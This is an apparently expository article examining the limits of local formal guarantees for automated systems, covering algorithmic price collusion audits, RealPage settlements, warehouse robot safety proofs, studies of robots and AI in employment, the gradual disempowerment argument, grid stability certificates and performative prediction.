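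regret = (the largest value of *u*(*p*, *q*₁) + … + *u*(*p*, *q*ₜ) for any fixed price *p*) − (*u*(*p*₁, *q*₁) + … + *u*(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ)).

A program has the no-regret property if its regret per period shrinks towards zero whatever the competitor does. Mathematicians have proved that such programs exist. The proof covers every possible sequence of the competitor's prices, so it uses a nondeterministic model, like the proof used to protect the battery's cells.

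Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed that regulators audit sellers by applying a statistical test to the data their pricing programs collect. The audit uses a stricter version of the property, known as calibrated regret or swap regret, which examines each price separately. If a seller charged £60 on some days and £40 on others, the test checks whether a different price would have earned more on the £60 days, then does the same for the £40 days. In a market with two sellers, average prices approach the competitive level if both keep this regret low.

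The plain version is too weak for an audit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that two sellers can both satisfy it while prices are arbitrarily high. In the paper's simulations, two ordinary no-regret programs settled at the competitive price, so such programs may seldom reach high prices by accident. But according to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), a competitor can deliberately manipulate a program that has only the plain property into charging high prices.

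That paper also describes a way to cheat the stricter audit. The audit requires information on a seller's costs, because a price of £50 may be competitive for a seller whose costs are £45 and excessive for one whose costs are £20. A seller with costs of £20 can pass by pricing as if they were £45, so the regulator would need reliable information about costs as well as prices.

### High prices without threats

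*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for markets where only one of two sellers has the no-regret property. If the other seller earns at least as much as it would by setting prices at random, the average price stays at or above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however small the price steps. This holds even if the first seller has the stricter property.

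Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each day one buyer, who would pay up to £100, takes the cheaper offer. If both sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to zero. Seller A uses a no-regret program. Seller B ignores A's prices and picks a price at random each morning, with every price from £0 to £100 equally likely.

If A charges £*p*, B's price is higher with probability 1 − *p*/100, so A earns *p* × (1 − *p*/100) on average.

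| A's price | Chance that A sells | A's average earnings per day |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 90% | £9 |
| £30 | 70% | £21 |
| £50 | 50% | £25 |
| £70 | 30% | £21 |
| £90 | 10% | £9 |

A's program therefore learns to charge £50. On half the days A sells at that price, and on the other half B sells at an average of £25. The buyer pays £37.50 on average, of which A receives £25 and B £12.50.

B can do much better with a different mix of random prices. Suppose the chance that B's price is above £*p* is 36.8/*p*, for every *p* between £36.80 and £100. A then earns an average of £36.80 a day (*p* × 36.8/*p*) at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment by B makes a price just under £100 A's best choice. A now sells on about 37% of days at nearly £100. B sells on the other days at an average of about £58, so it also earns about £36.80 a day. The buyer pays almost £74 a day on average.

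This matches the figure of 2/*e*, or about 74% of the monopoly price, that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found by computer for markets with up to 200 possible prices. Their general proof guarantees a competitor only about 1% of the monopoly revenue, because it covers any competitor that does as well as random pricing. The main model also has just two sellers and a buyer who always buys, though the theorem extends to a market in which the higher-priced seller keeps some customers.

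B makes no threat, because its prices do not depend on A's. A is doing as well as it can against B. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if A's program has the stricter property, neither seller could gain much by switching to any other program, so the high price can last.

B would fail a regret audit. With A charging nearly £100, a fixed price of £98 would have earned B almost £98 a day instead of £36.80. But the audit holds A's prices fixed, much as the home battery's proof held the price of electricity fixed. If B had charged £98 every day, A's program would soon have undercut it.

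A certificate for A therefore does little for the buyer unless B has one too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices in their simplest market become competitive if both sellers use standard no-regret methods that favour whichever price has the best average record. A regulator could aim for this by auditing every seller in a market, but would have to repeat the audits whenever a seller joined or changed its software.

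### Rental software and the law

According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, US courts have interpreted the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, as requiring an express agreement between competitors for a violation. Two companies whose programs arrive at high prices separately would probably not break it. The largest cases so far concern landlords who used the same supplier of pricing software.

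RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. In 2022 an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica showed how the software helped landlords set rents. Renters then sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and the US Justice Department later brought its own case. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the department alleged that the software drew on confidential information from competing landlords. It is easier to argue that there was an agreement here than in a case involving two separate programs, because landlords knowingly gave their data to a common supplier.

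RealPage and the US Department of Justice reached a settlement in November 2025 (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*), and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases (MLex, 2026, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*). It must also remove or redesign features that limit rent reductions or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it does.

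The renters' case ended separately in October 2026, when a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The same court had ruled in July that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The District's own case has no trial date because a judge cancelled the one set for March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

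Lawyers disagree about how much the federal settlement changes. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* tells landlords they can carry on mostly as before, because RealPage may keep selling its software. But the restrictions on data are broad. A proposed judgment against a landlord, which the Justice Department (2026) filed in July 2026, covers past, present and future information about individual properties, including signed rents, if someone could reasonably use it to work out rents or demand.

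Keppo and colleagues think their results support such restrictions, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less data. But the agents in that experiment had unequal data, whereas the settlement takes the same confidential data away from every RealPage customer. Landlords can also still see one another's advertised rents. The programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated used only past prices, which any online shop or petrol station can observe, so they would have met the settlement's limits on data and still charged too much.

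Calvano and colleagues suggest another use for the courts' powers. Authorities that suspect collusion could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its industry, which isn't possible with a human sales manager. They could force a price cut in the simulation and see whether the program punishes it. Even if it did, current US law would require them to prove an agreement.

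## Robots that are safe to work beside, and the jobs around them

Pricing software can cost customers money, and robots can take work away from people even if no robot ever hurts anyone and every order leaves on time. The local guarantee here is a proof or certificate that a robot will not injure the people around it, sometimes along with a proof that the software directing the robots will meet its schedule.

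### What an engineer can prove about a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries shelves around a warehouse at up to 1.5 metres per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react to a person and then slows by 3 metres per second every second. From full speed it needs 0.1 + 1.5/3 = 0.6 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in the same time. Together they close a gap of 1.485 metres, so a robot that brakes whenever somebody comes within 1.5 metres will stop before they touch.

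The nondeterministic world model allows the person to turn, stop or walk backwards, and the proof covers every case as long as nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. For a robot arm that has to touch people, an engineer can instead cap its speed and motor power so that the force of a collision never exceeds a stated limit.

Similar proofs are possible for schedules. Suppose the warehouse has 20 robots, each trip takes at most three minutes, and at most 20 orders arrive in any three minutes. When a new order arrives, at most 19 others have arrived in the last three minutes. If every earlier order set off at once, only the robots handling those orders can still be busy, so at least one robot is free for the new order. By induction, every order sets off as soon as it arrives.

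Neither proof covers employment. The braking proof models a worker only as a body with a maximum speed, and the scheduling proof doesn't include workers. Both proofs would hold in a warehouse with no staff. How many people a warehouse employs depends on what managers decide after the robots arrive and on how much the company sells.

The guarantee may even speed up automation. A robot that reliably stops for people needs no safety fence, so a company can use it where a fenced machine would not fit.

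### French factories that bought robots

In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. They used customs records, tax files, suppliers' client lists and a government survey to identify 598 firms that had bought industrial robots. These were about 1% of the firms, but they tended to be larger and together employed about a fifth of all manufacturing workers. The researchers recorded which firms bought robots but not the robots' safety features, and the effects they found do not depend on whether a robot could injure anyone.

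Hours worked at the firms with robots rose by 10.9% relative to similar firms without them. The value the firms with robots added to their materials rose by 20%, while workers' share of that value fell by 4.3 percentage points. At a typical firm in this group, the robots came with more jobs.

The robots may not have caused all of this growth, since a firm that expects to grow has more reason to invest. Some of it came at the expense of competitors. Among exporters, firms with robots lowered their prices by an estimated 1% to 5.7%, although the estimates are imprecise. To measure the effect on competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much of each firm's market belonged to other firms that had bought robots. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%.

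They then combined the gains and losses for manufacturing as a whole:

- Firms with robots employed 20% of the workers and grew by 3.5%, which added 0.7% to employment.
- Competition from those firms lowered employment by 25% × 15.6%, or 3.9%. The 15.6% is less than 20% because a firm does not compete with itself.

The total is a fall of 3.2%. The 10.9% growth figure counts a workshop with 20 employees as much as a factory with 5,000. Weighting firms by employment reduces it to 5.4%, and also allowing for competitors' robots reduces it to 3.5%.

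Other versions of the calculation give falls of between 1.2% and 4.1%. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared industries directly and found lower employment in those that had bought more robots, but none of those estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. The loss at competitors is statistically clearer, so the evidence that robots moved jobs between firms is stronger than the evidence for any exact total.

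Every firm that buys robots can report more jobs while total employment in its industry falls. In a hypothetical industry, ten firms each employ 100 people, and each worker makes 10 crates a day, so the industry sells 10,000 crates a day. Two firms buy robots, which raise their output to 15 crates per worker. They cut their prices, and each now sells 1,650 crates a day. The lower prices raise the industry's total sales to 10,100 crates, which leaves 6,800 for the other eight firms. Each firm with robots now needs 110 workers, but the other eight need only 680 in total, down from 800, so employment in the industry falls from 1,000 to 900.

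| Firms | Crates per worker | Crates sold by each firm | Jobs at each firm | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with robots | 15 | 1,650 | 110 | 220 |
| 8 without robots | 10 | 850 | 85 | 680 |
| All 10 | | | | 900 |

Although the two firms with robots employ 10% more people than before, the industry as a whole employs 10% fewer. If the other eight firms buy the same robots to win their customers back, every worker in the industry will make 15 crates a day. The industry would then have to sell 15,000 crates a day to employ 1,000 people again.

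An engineer who wanted to protect jobs might add a clause to the robot's specification requiring that the firm using it not cut its workforce. Both firms in the example would satisfy that clause, which treats competitors' sales as fixed, much as the home battery's proof treated the price of electricity as fixed.

The French estimate covers only manufacturing. Automation could also add jobs in other industries, because a family that pays less for furniture has more to spend in restaurants, and a factory that produces more may need more accountants. Acemoglu and colleagues say their method cannot capture such gains. Comparisons between regions can capture some of them, because they include all the jobs in each one.

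### Why American regions lost jobs and German regions did not

Economists rarely know how many robots each region has, so they predict it from the region's industries:

predicted new robots per worker = the sum over all industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry nationally).

If car makers nationally add 100 robots per 1,000 workers and other industries add none, a region where a tenth of workers make cars has a predicted exposure of 10 robots per 1,000 workers. A national boom in car sales could increase both robots and jobs, so the researchers also use robot purchases in other rich countries to isolate the increase in robots that comes from better technology.

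Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this method to the United States for 1990 to 2007. Each additional robot replaced about 3.3 workers nationally, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*, and one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), which summarises an earlier draft, reports a loss of 5.6 workers per robot in the local labour market. The local loss is larger partly because the region with the robots loses the jobs, while customers nationwide gain from cheaper goods.

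Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, repeated the exercise for 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs but came with about 2.0 new jobs elsewhere in the region, so total employment hardly changed. Nearly all the new jobs were in services for other businesses, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Neither the loss nor the gain is clearly different from zero under the more cautious of the study's two measures of uncertainty. Dauth and colleagues still found little change in total employment when they varied the method.

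The French and German results are compatible, because robots seem to have reduced manufacturing employment in both countries and the French study did not look for new jobs in services. The German and US results do conflict, and there are several likely causes.

German manufacturing lost about half as many jobs per robot, and the losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions. Dismissing workers is expensive in Germany, so firms often moved people to new tasks. Workers in regions with more robots were more likely to stay at their original plant, and their new jobs there tended to pay better. Workers who had to leave lost earnings and did not easily recover them.

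The growth in services came mainly from regions with many robots in car factories. Germany exports many cars, so cheaper production can bring in many extra sales. Some of the German gain may therefore be a loss for car workers in other countries, just as the growth of French firms that bought robots was a loss for their competitors. Comparing German regions cannot detect such losses abroad. Some of the service jobs may also be old jobs with a new employer. If a car maker hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaning jobs move from manufacturing to services in the statistics.

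Young people bore most of the adjustment in Germany. Factories hired fewer of them, so they started their careers in services instead. More of them also went to college or university rather than into vocational training, which is why Dauth and colleagues think the long-term effect on them could even be positive. A count of layoffs would not show these changes, because it doesn't include people who were never hired.

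### Amazon's warehouses in 2026

Amazon now has well over a million warehouse robots and roughly as many employees (Koetsier, 2026, *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*). Its US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and October 2025, to almost 1.2 million (*New York Times* report reproduced by apicciano, *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*). The French study would lead us to expect this growth, since Amazon is the kind of large firm that buys robots and expands. Amazon's headcount does not measure what happened to jobs at the shops and warehouses that lost sales to it.

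At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots carry goods, sort parcels and move carts. Stenlund's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (2026), a Swedish account of a visit by Business Insider, reports that the robots had not made the staff redundant by autumn 2026. More of the work was now monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, similar to the new tasks that German factories found for their workers. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that a senior manager was unsure about the long-term effect on jobs. This is weak evidence about the rest of the company, because it comes from a single warehouse that lets journalists in.

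Robots can also change the jobs that remain. Researchers cited by the Polish site Spider's Web in *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026) point to hidden downsides of automation, which may include a faster pace of work for people. A robot with a valid proof of safe braking can keep its distance from every worker and still deliver shelves so quickly that the people who unpack them have to hurry.

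The largest figures about Amazon are forecasts. The company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033 while sales doubled, according to internal documents described in NewsNation's *Amazon hopes robots can replace 600K future hires*. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view, and it cited its plans to hire 250,000 seasonal workers, according to Particle News' *Leaked Amazon papers outline 75% automation push*. A year later, Amazon announced record Christmas hiring, Hale (2026) reports in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*.

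The Christmas hiring is consistent with the forecast, because seasonal jobs are temporary and a growing company can avoid 600,000 hires without dismissing anybody. A better test would compare the number of people Amazon employs with the number of items it ships. The forecast also depends on robots working as planned, which they sometimes don't. In October 2025 Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By February 2026 it had stopped using the system in its operations, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, although it planned to reuse the technology.

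### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Generative AI, which writes text and code, has spread through offices much faster than robots spread through factories. It has no safety proof like the robot's, but it provides the most recent evidence on how automation affects employment.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, divided the ranking into fifths, and compared employment in each fifth between November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026.

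| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | About +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | About +4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |

These figures show no sign of widespread job losses. But if young workers in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, their employment would be at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, a gap of about 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, as in the German factories. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

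Brynjolfsson and colleagues give reasons to suspect that AI caused the gap, though they do not claim to have shown it. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

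*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, lists the weaknesses of their evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Exposed occupations were also following somewhat different trends before generative AI became common. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction, but they depend more on the exact method after improvements to the data.

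Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no comparable effect on unemployment. They used a US government survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August, when unemployment in this group is highest. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Official unemployment figures leave out graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

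Both studies could be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Comparing summer 2026 with the previous four summers could also hide an effect that began in 2023 and grew slowly. And the survey reaches far fewer young workers than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment. But if AI had sharply reduced the jobs open to graduates, unemployment should have risen a lot by now, and it hasn't.

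There is already evidence against at least one forecast. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years. They also cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has. Amodei's warning is about future years, so figures from one summer cannot show whether he is right.

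### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over their economies and governments if machines eventually do almost all the work, as the more drastic forecasts predict. They argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power, and that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Nora Ammann, a co-author, now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

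Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and these institutions need people to do the work. The paper notes that US workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A coffee company, for example, needs farmers, drivers and baristas, as well as customers with wages to spend. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in an economy without it.

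Kulveit and colleagues suppose that AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, including management. In that case, a company that insists on human decisions would lose business to one that does not. Investors would prefer workers they can copy for the price of some computing, and human labour is subject to taxes and legal protections that do not apply to AI labour. When people expect a machine to take over a skill, fewer of them would spend years learning it, which would make the machine harder to do without.

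As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them. If a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits, a 30% tax on both raises 30, including 18 from wages. If AI then triples the country's income to 300 but wages fall to a tenth of the total, or 30, the same tax raises 90, of which only 9 comes from wages. The government has three times as much money, but a general strike that once threatened at least 60% of its revenue now threatens about 10%.

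The government could still tax the profits and pay everybody a generous income. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say over the economy. They call the worse outcome absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

The last part of the argument is that these losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A government that no longer relies on taxes from workers has less reason to resist those companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an irreversible loss of human control, and possibly in extinction.

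The harm in this story comes from changes in who needs whom, which neither machine's specification describes. It can happen even if the warehouse robot stops for everyone who comes near it and the tax software collects exactly the right amount.

### Objections to the argument

Past technology has usually left people better off and created new kinds of work, which gives some reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex ones, which AI may also be able to do.

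The German evidence supports the objection for industrial robots. Services grew as manufacturing shrank, and young people responded by studying more, whereas the disempowerment argument implies that they would invest less in their skills. But the new jobs were in business services, some of which AI may also be able to provide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. More time at university may therefore protect young people less from AI than it did from robots.

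Another objection is that people would notice the problem and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic growth could hide the loss of influence, and that the companies gaining power would use it to prevent a response. They show that stopping the process could be difficult, but not that people would fail. Some of the warning signs are also easy to track. In French manufacturing, the share of value added that went to workers fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, largely because of the big firms that bought robots. If economists can measure a change that small in one sector, they could detect a much larger fall across a whole economy.

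German workers also seem to have influenced how automation affected them, since fewer lost their jobs where unions were strong. This only partly supports the objection, because unions get their strength mainly from employers' need for their members, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. If they are right, societies would have to secure other protections while workers still have bargaining power.

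It is also doubtful that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's work. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have left the workforce, but pensioners can vote and younger voters expect to retire one day. This suggests that political rights can protect people without jobs as long as governments respect those rights. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments have so far also needed workers and taxpayers, so nobody knows how well the right to vote would survive if governments no longer needed them. This may be the hardest part of the argument to test in advance.

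A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. The process could itself interrupt that progress. If wages collapse, companies may lose the customers whose spending pays for better AI, and governments facing unrest may restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require sudden leaps in AI, but it does require progress to continue until machines can replace most human work. A long interruption before then would give people more time to respond while employers and governments still depended on them.

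## Methods for proving something about many systems at once

A proof that a warehouse robot will stop for people covers that robot and the people near it, but not its effect on jobs. Engineers and mathematicians have several ways to reason about larger groups of systems, which differ mainly in how much they must assume about people. Methods for connected machines have advanced furthest, because a machine's maker can write down how its controller reacts to neighbouring machines.

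### Two controllers on one power line

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers check a large system one part at a time. They prove that each part guarantees certain behaviour if its neighbours meet stated assumptions, and then check that the neighbours' guarantees satisfy those assumptions.

Suppose two controllers regulate the voltage at the two ends of a power line, and *x* and *y* are the errors at each end in volts. Every second, each controller halves its own error but picks up part of its neighbour's:

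new *x* = 0.5 × *x* + 0.2 × *y*

new *y* = 0.5 × *y* + 0.8 × *x*.

The maker of the first controller promises to keep *x* within 10 volts, assuming that *y* stays within 20. The proof is that the new *x* is at most 5 + 4 = 9. The maker of the second promises to keep *y* within 20 volts, assuming that *x* stays within 10, and the new *y* is at most 10 + 8 = 18. Each promise relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular because the new errors depend only on the errors a second earlier. If both promises hold now, both will hold a second later, and by induction they always will.

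The promises limit the errors but don't show that the errors shrink to zero. To prove that, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep falling until the system is at rest, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Here they can use *V*, the larger of the size of *x* and half the size of *y*. The new *x* is at most 0.5*V* + 0.2 × 2*V* = 0.9*V*. The new *y* is at most 0.5 × 2*V* + 0.8*V* = 1.8*V*, and half of that is also 0.9*V*. So *V* falls by at least 10% every second.

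The small-gain condition gives the same answer with less work. If *y* stayed at 1 volt, *x* would settle at 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 volts, so the first controller has a gain of 0.4. By the same calculation, the second has a gain of 1.6. A disturbance that passes through both comes back at 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 of its original size. This is the loop gain again, and it is below one, as the condition requires.

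Suppose the owner of the first controller replaces it with one that picks up 40% of the neighbour's error. The new controller is still stable on its own, but its gain is 0.8, the loop gain is 1.28, and the errors grow by about 7% a second. The two makers can no longer make compatible promises. Whatever limit the first maker sets on *x*, it needs *y* to stay within 1.25 times that limit, but the second maker can only promise to keep *y* within 1.6 times that limit.

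Capucci and Myers (2026), both supported by ARIA, give rules for combining stability proofs based on Lyapunov functions in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. The rules cover ordinary programs, systems with random behaviour and systems governed by differential equations. Engineers who use them must also check that there is "enough slack", meaning that each part settles down strongly enough to absorb what its neighbours add. The worked example is a chain in which the first system affects the second but not the reverse, so it avoids the hardest case, and practical tools are left to future work. Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, builds up limits on gain step by step for systems connected in series, in parallel and in loops.

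In a grid or a market, a device may interact with thousands of others instead of one. If each of *N* identical devices has a gain of *g* from every other device, the small-gain condition becomes (*N* − 1) × *g* < 1. With 200,000 devices, *g* must be below about five millionths. A maker can't promise to meet this limit without knowing how many devices other people will buy, and the same problem arose with the home battery's price tolerance.

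### Grid certificates that hold for any number of devices

Some properties hold however many devices people connect. A device is passive if, when something disturbs the voltage at its terminals, it never gives back more energy than it has absorbed. Any number of passive devices connected together form a passive system, so a grid is stable if every device and every line on it is passive.

Requiring passivity would exclude many modern inverters that are stable in practice. *Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates* (Gorbunov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that common designs of grid-forming inverter, which set voltage and frequency themselves instead of following the grid, are not passive at low frequencies whatever their settings.

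Their alternative weights the test differently at each frequency. If every device and line passes with the same weighting, any network built from them is stable, whatever its shape or size. A computer searches for the weighting that leaves the largest margin, or proves that no weighting of that type works. The method needs only measurements of how each device responds at its terminals, so manufacturers can keep their software secret. In a standard test grid with 39 connection points and ten inverters, it certified a wider range of settings than simpler weightings did.

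*Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices* (Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar certificate that holds at any point of any network, provided the lines' ratio of resistance to reactance stays within a stated range. *Decentralised Plug-and-Play Stability Conditions for AC Grids* (Hallinan and Lestas, 2026) proposes conditions of this type as a basis for grid codes, the rules equipment must meet before it can connect. A laboratory could then learn something about the whole grid's stability by testing one inverter, which was not possible with the German certificates for disconnecting at 50.2 Hz.

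The certificates still depend on how heavily people use the grid. Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids*, derived a limit on how strongly inverters may adjust their voltage. Suppose voltages are equal throughout the grid and every line is equally loaded. The limit is then proportional to

1 / (1/cos *θ* − 1),

where *θ* is the phase angle between the two ends of a line, and the power on the line is proportional to sin *θ*. When *θ* rises from 30 to 45 degrees, the lines carry 41% more power but the strongest permitted setting falls by 63%. A grid that exceeds the limit is not necessarily unstable, but it no longer has a proof. Wang and colleagues warn that certificates derived for a lightly loaded grid can be too optimistic for a stressed one. Gorbunov and colleagues can include several operating conditions in their search,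 although each one makes a suitable weighting harder to find.

A more serious limitation is that all these certificates cover only small disturbances, to which devices respond almost proportionally. They do not cover a data centre that drops from full demand to zero in a fraction of a second. Every device in northern Virginia could have held such a certificate and still disconnected at the same moment, so grid codes would also need limits on shared disconnection thresholds.

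### A model that allows any behaviour

Engineers can leave people out of proofs about controllers as long as the number of devices and the load on the grid stay within stated limits. When people's choices matter directly, engineers can use a nondeterministic model, but they have to decide how many behaviours it should allow.

Suppose a town's power line can carry 70 MW, and a fleet of batteries can add 20 MW during the evening peak. Engineers want to prove that there will be no power cuts. If every household switched on everything it owned, demand could reach 300 MW, and no controller could prevent a cut. The highest demand on record is 70 MW, so the engineers assume that demand will never exceed 80 MW. The batteries then have to supply at most 10 MW, and the proof is easy. But it depends on the 80 MW limit, which is based on past habits and a guess about the future.

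Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can inspect them and monitor them while the system runs. In the town, a meter on the power line can check the assumption every second, which nobody could do if the assumption were hidden in a neural network's training data.

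The reply works less well when the automation changes what people do. Suppose dependable evening power persuades families to replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, and peak demand grows by 2 MW a year. It passes 80 MW after five years and 90 MW after ten, which is the most that the line and the batteries can supply together. The monitor warns the town at 80 MW, leaving five years to build a second line. But if a fashion for electric heating or one very cold night adds 25 MW in a single winter, the warning comes too late to prevent a power cut.

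The monitor also needs a safe fallback. When the batteries were new, the town could have turned them off without harm because the line could carry the whole load. After five years, people have come to rely on the automation, and turning the batteries off at the peak would leave the town 10 MW short.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists used past data to estimate how households and firms responded to economic conditions, then used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people decide how to respond partly by considering the current policy, so a new policy can change the relationships on which the prediction depends. The town's record of 70 MW has the same weakness, because it comes from years without batteries. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that powerful AI is likely to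 create unprecedented situations, and they say engineers should assume it will.

### A model that limits how strongly people respond

One answer to Lucas is to include people's response to the system in the model. Engineers need not know exactly what people will do if they can bound how much behaviour changes when the system changes. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning, takes this approach. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as the study of predictions that change what they predict, which can make them wrong or self-fulfilling. For example, if an app forecasts a traffic jam, drivers may take another road and the jam may never form.

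According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the subject, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasts were invalid because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. Later scholars answered that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that comes true after people react to it, as long as small changes in the prediction do not cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

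In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a condition under which simple retraining finds such a prediction. A company deploys a model, observes how people behave, fits the model to the new data and repeats. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, state the condition as

*ρ* = *L* × *β* / *α* < 1.

*L* is the sensitivity, the most that people's behaviour can shift when the model changes by one unit. *β* and *α* describe the loss, the measure of error that the company minimises. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and *α* is its smallest curvature, so *β*/*α* limits how far a shift in the data can move the next model. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most *ρ*, so *ρ* acts like a loop gain.

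For example, a bus company might run *θ* buses an hour at a cost of *θ*²/2 and earn *θ* × *z*, where *z* is the number of passengers on each bus. More frequent buses attract more passengers, so *z* is 0.8 × *θ*. The company's planning software takes *z* from last year's data and sets *θ* equal to it, which is the most profitable choice for that *z*. Here *α* and *β* are both 1 and *L* is 0.8, so retraining must converge.

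| Year | Buses an hour | Passengers per bus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

Retraining eventually leaves no bus service. Each year the software makes the best choice given its current passengers, which is to cut the service by a fifth, and the cut drives more passengers away. Once there are no buses, there are no passengers and no reason to start a service, so the result is stable. It is also the least profitable choice available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) uses a similar construction to prove that the only stable point can be the worst possible one. Proving that retraining converges therefore does not show that its result is acceptable.

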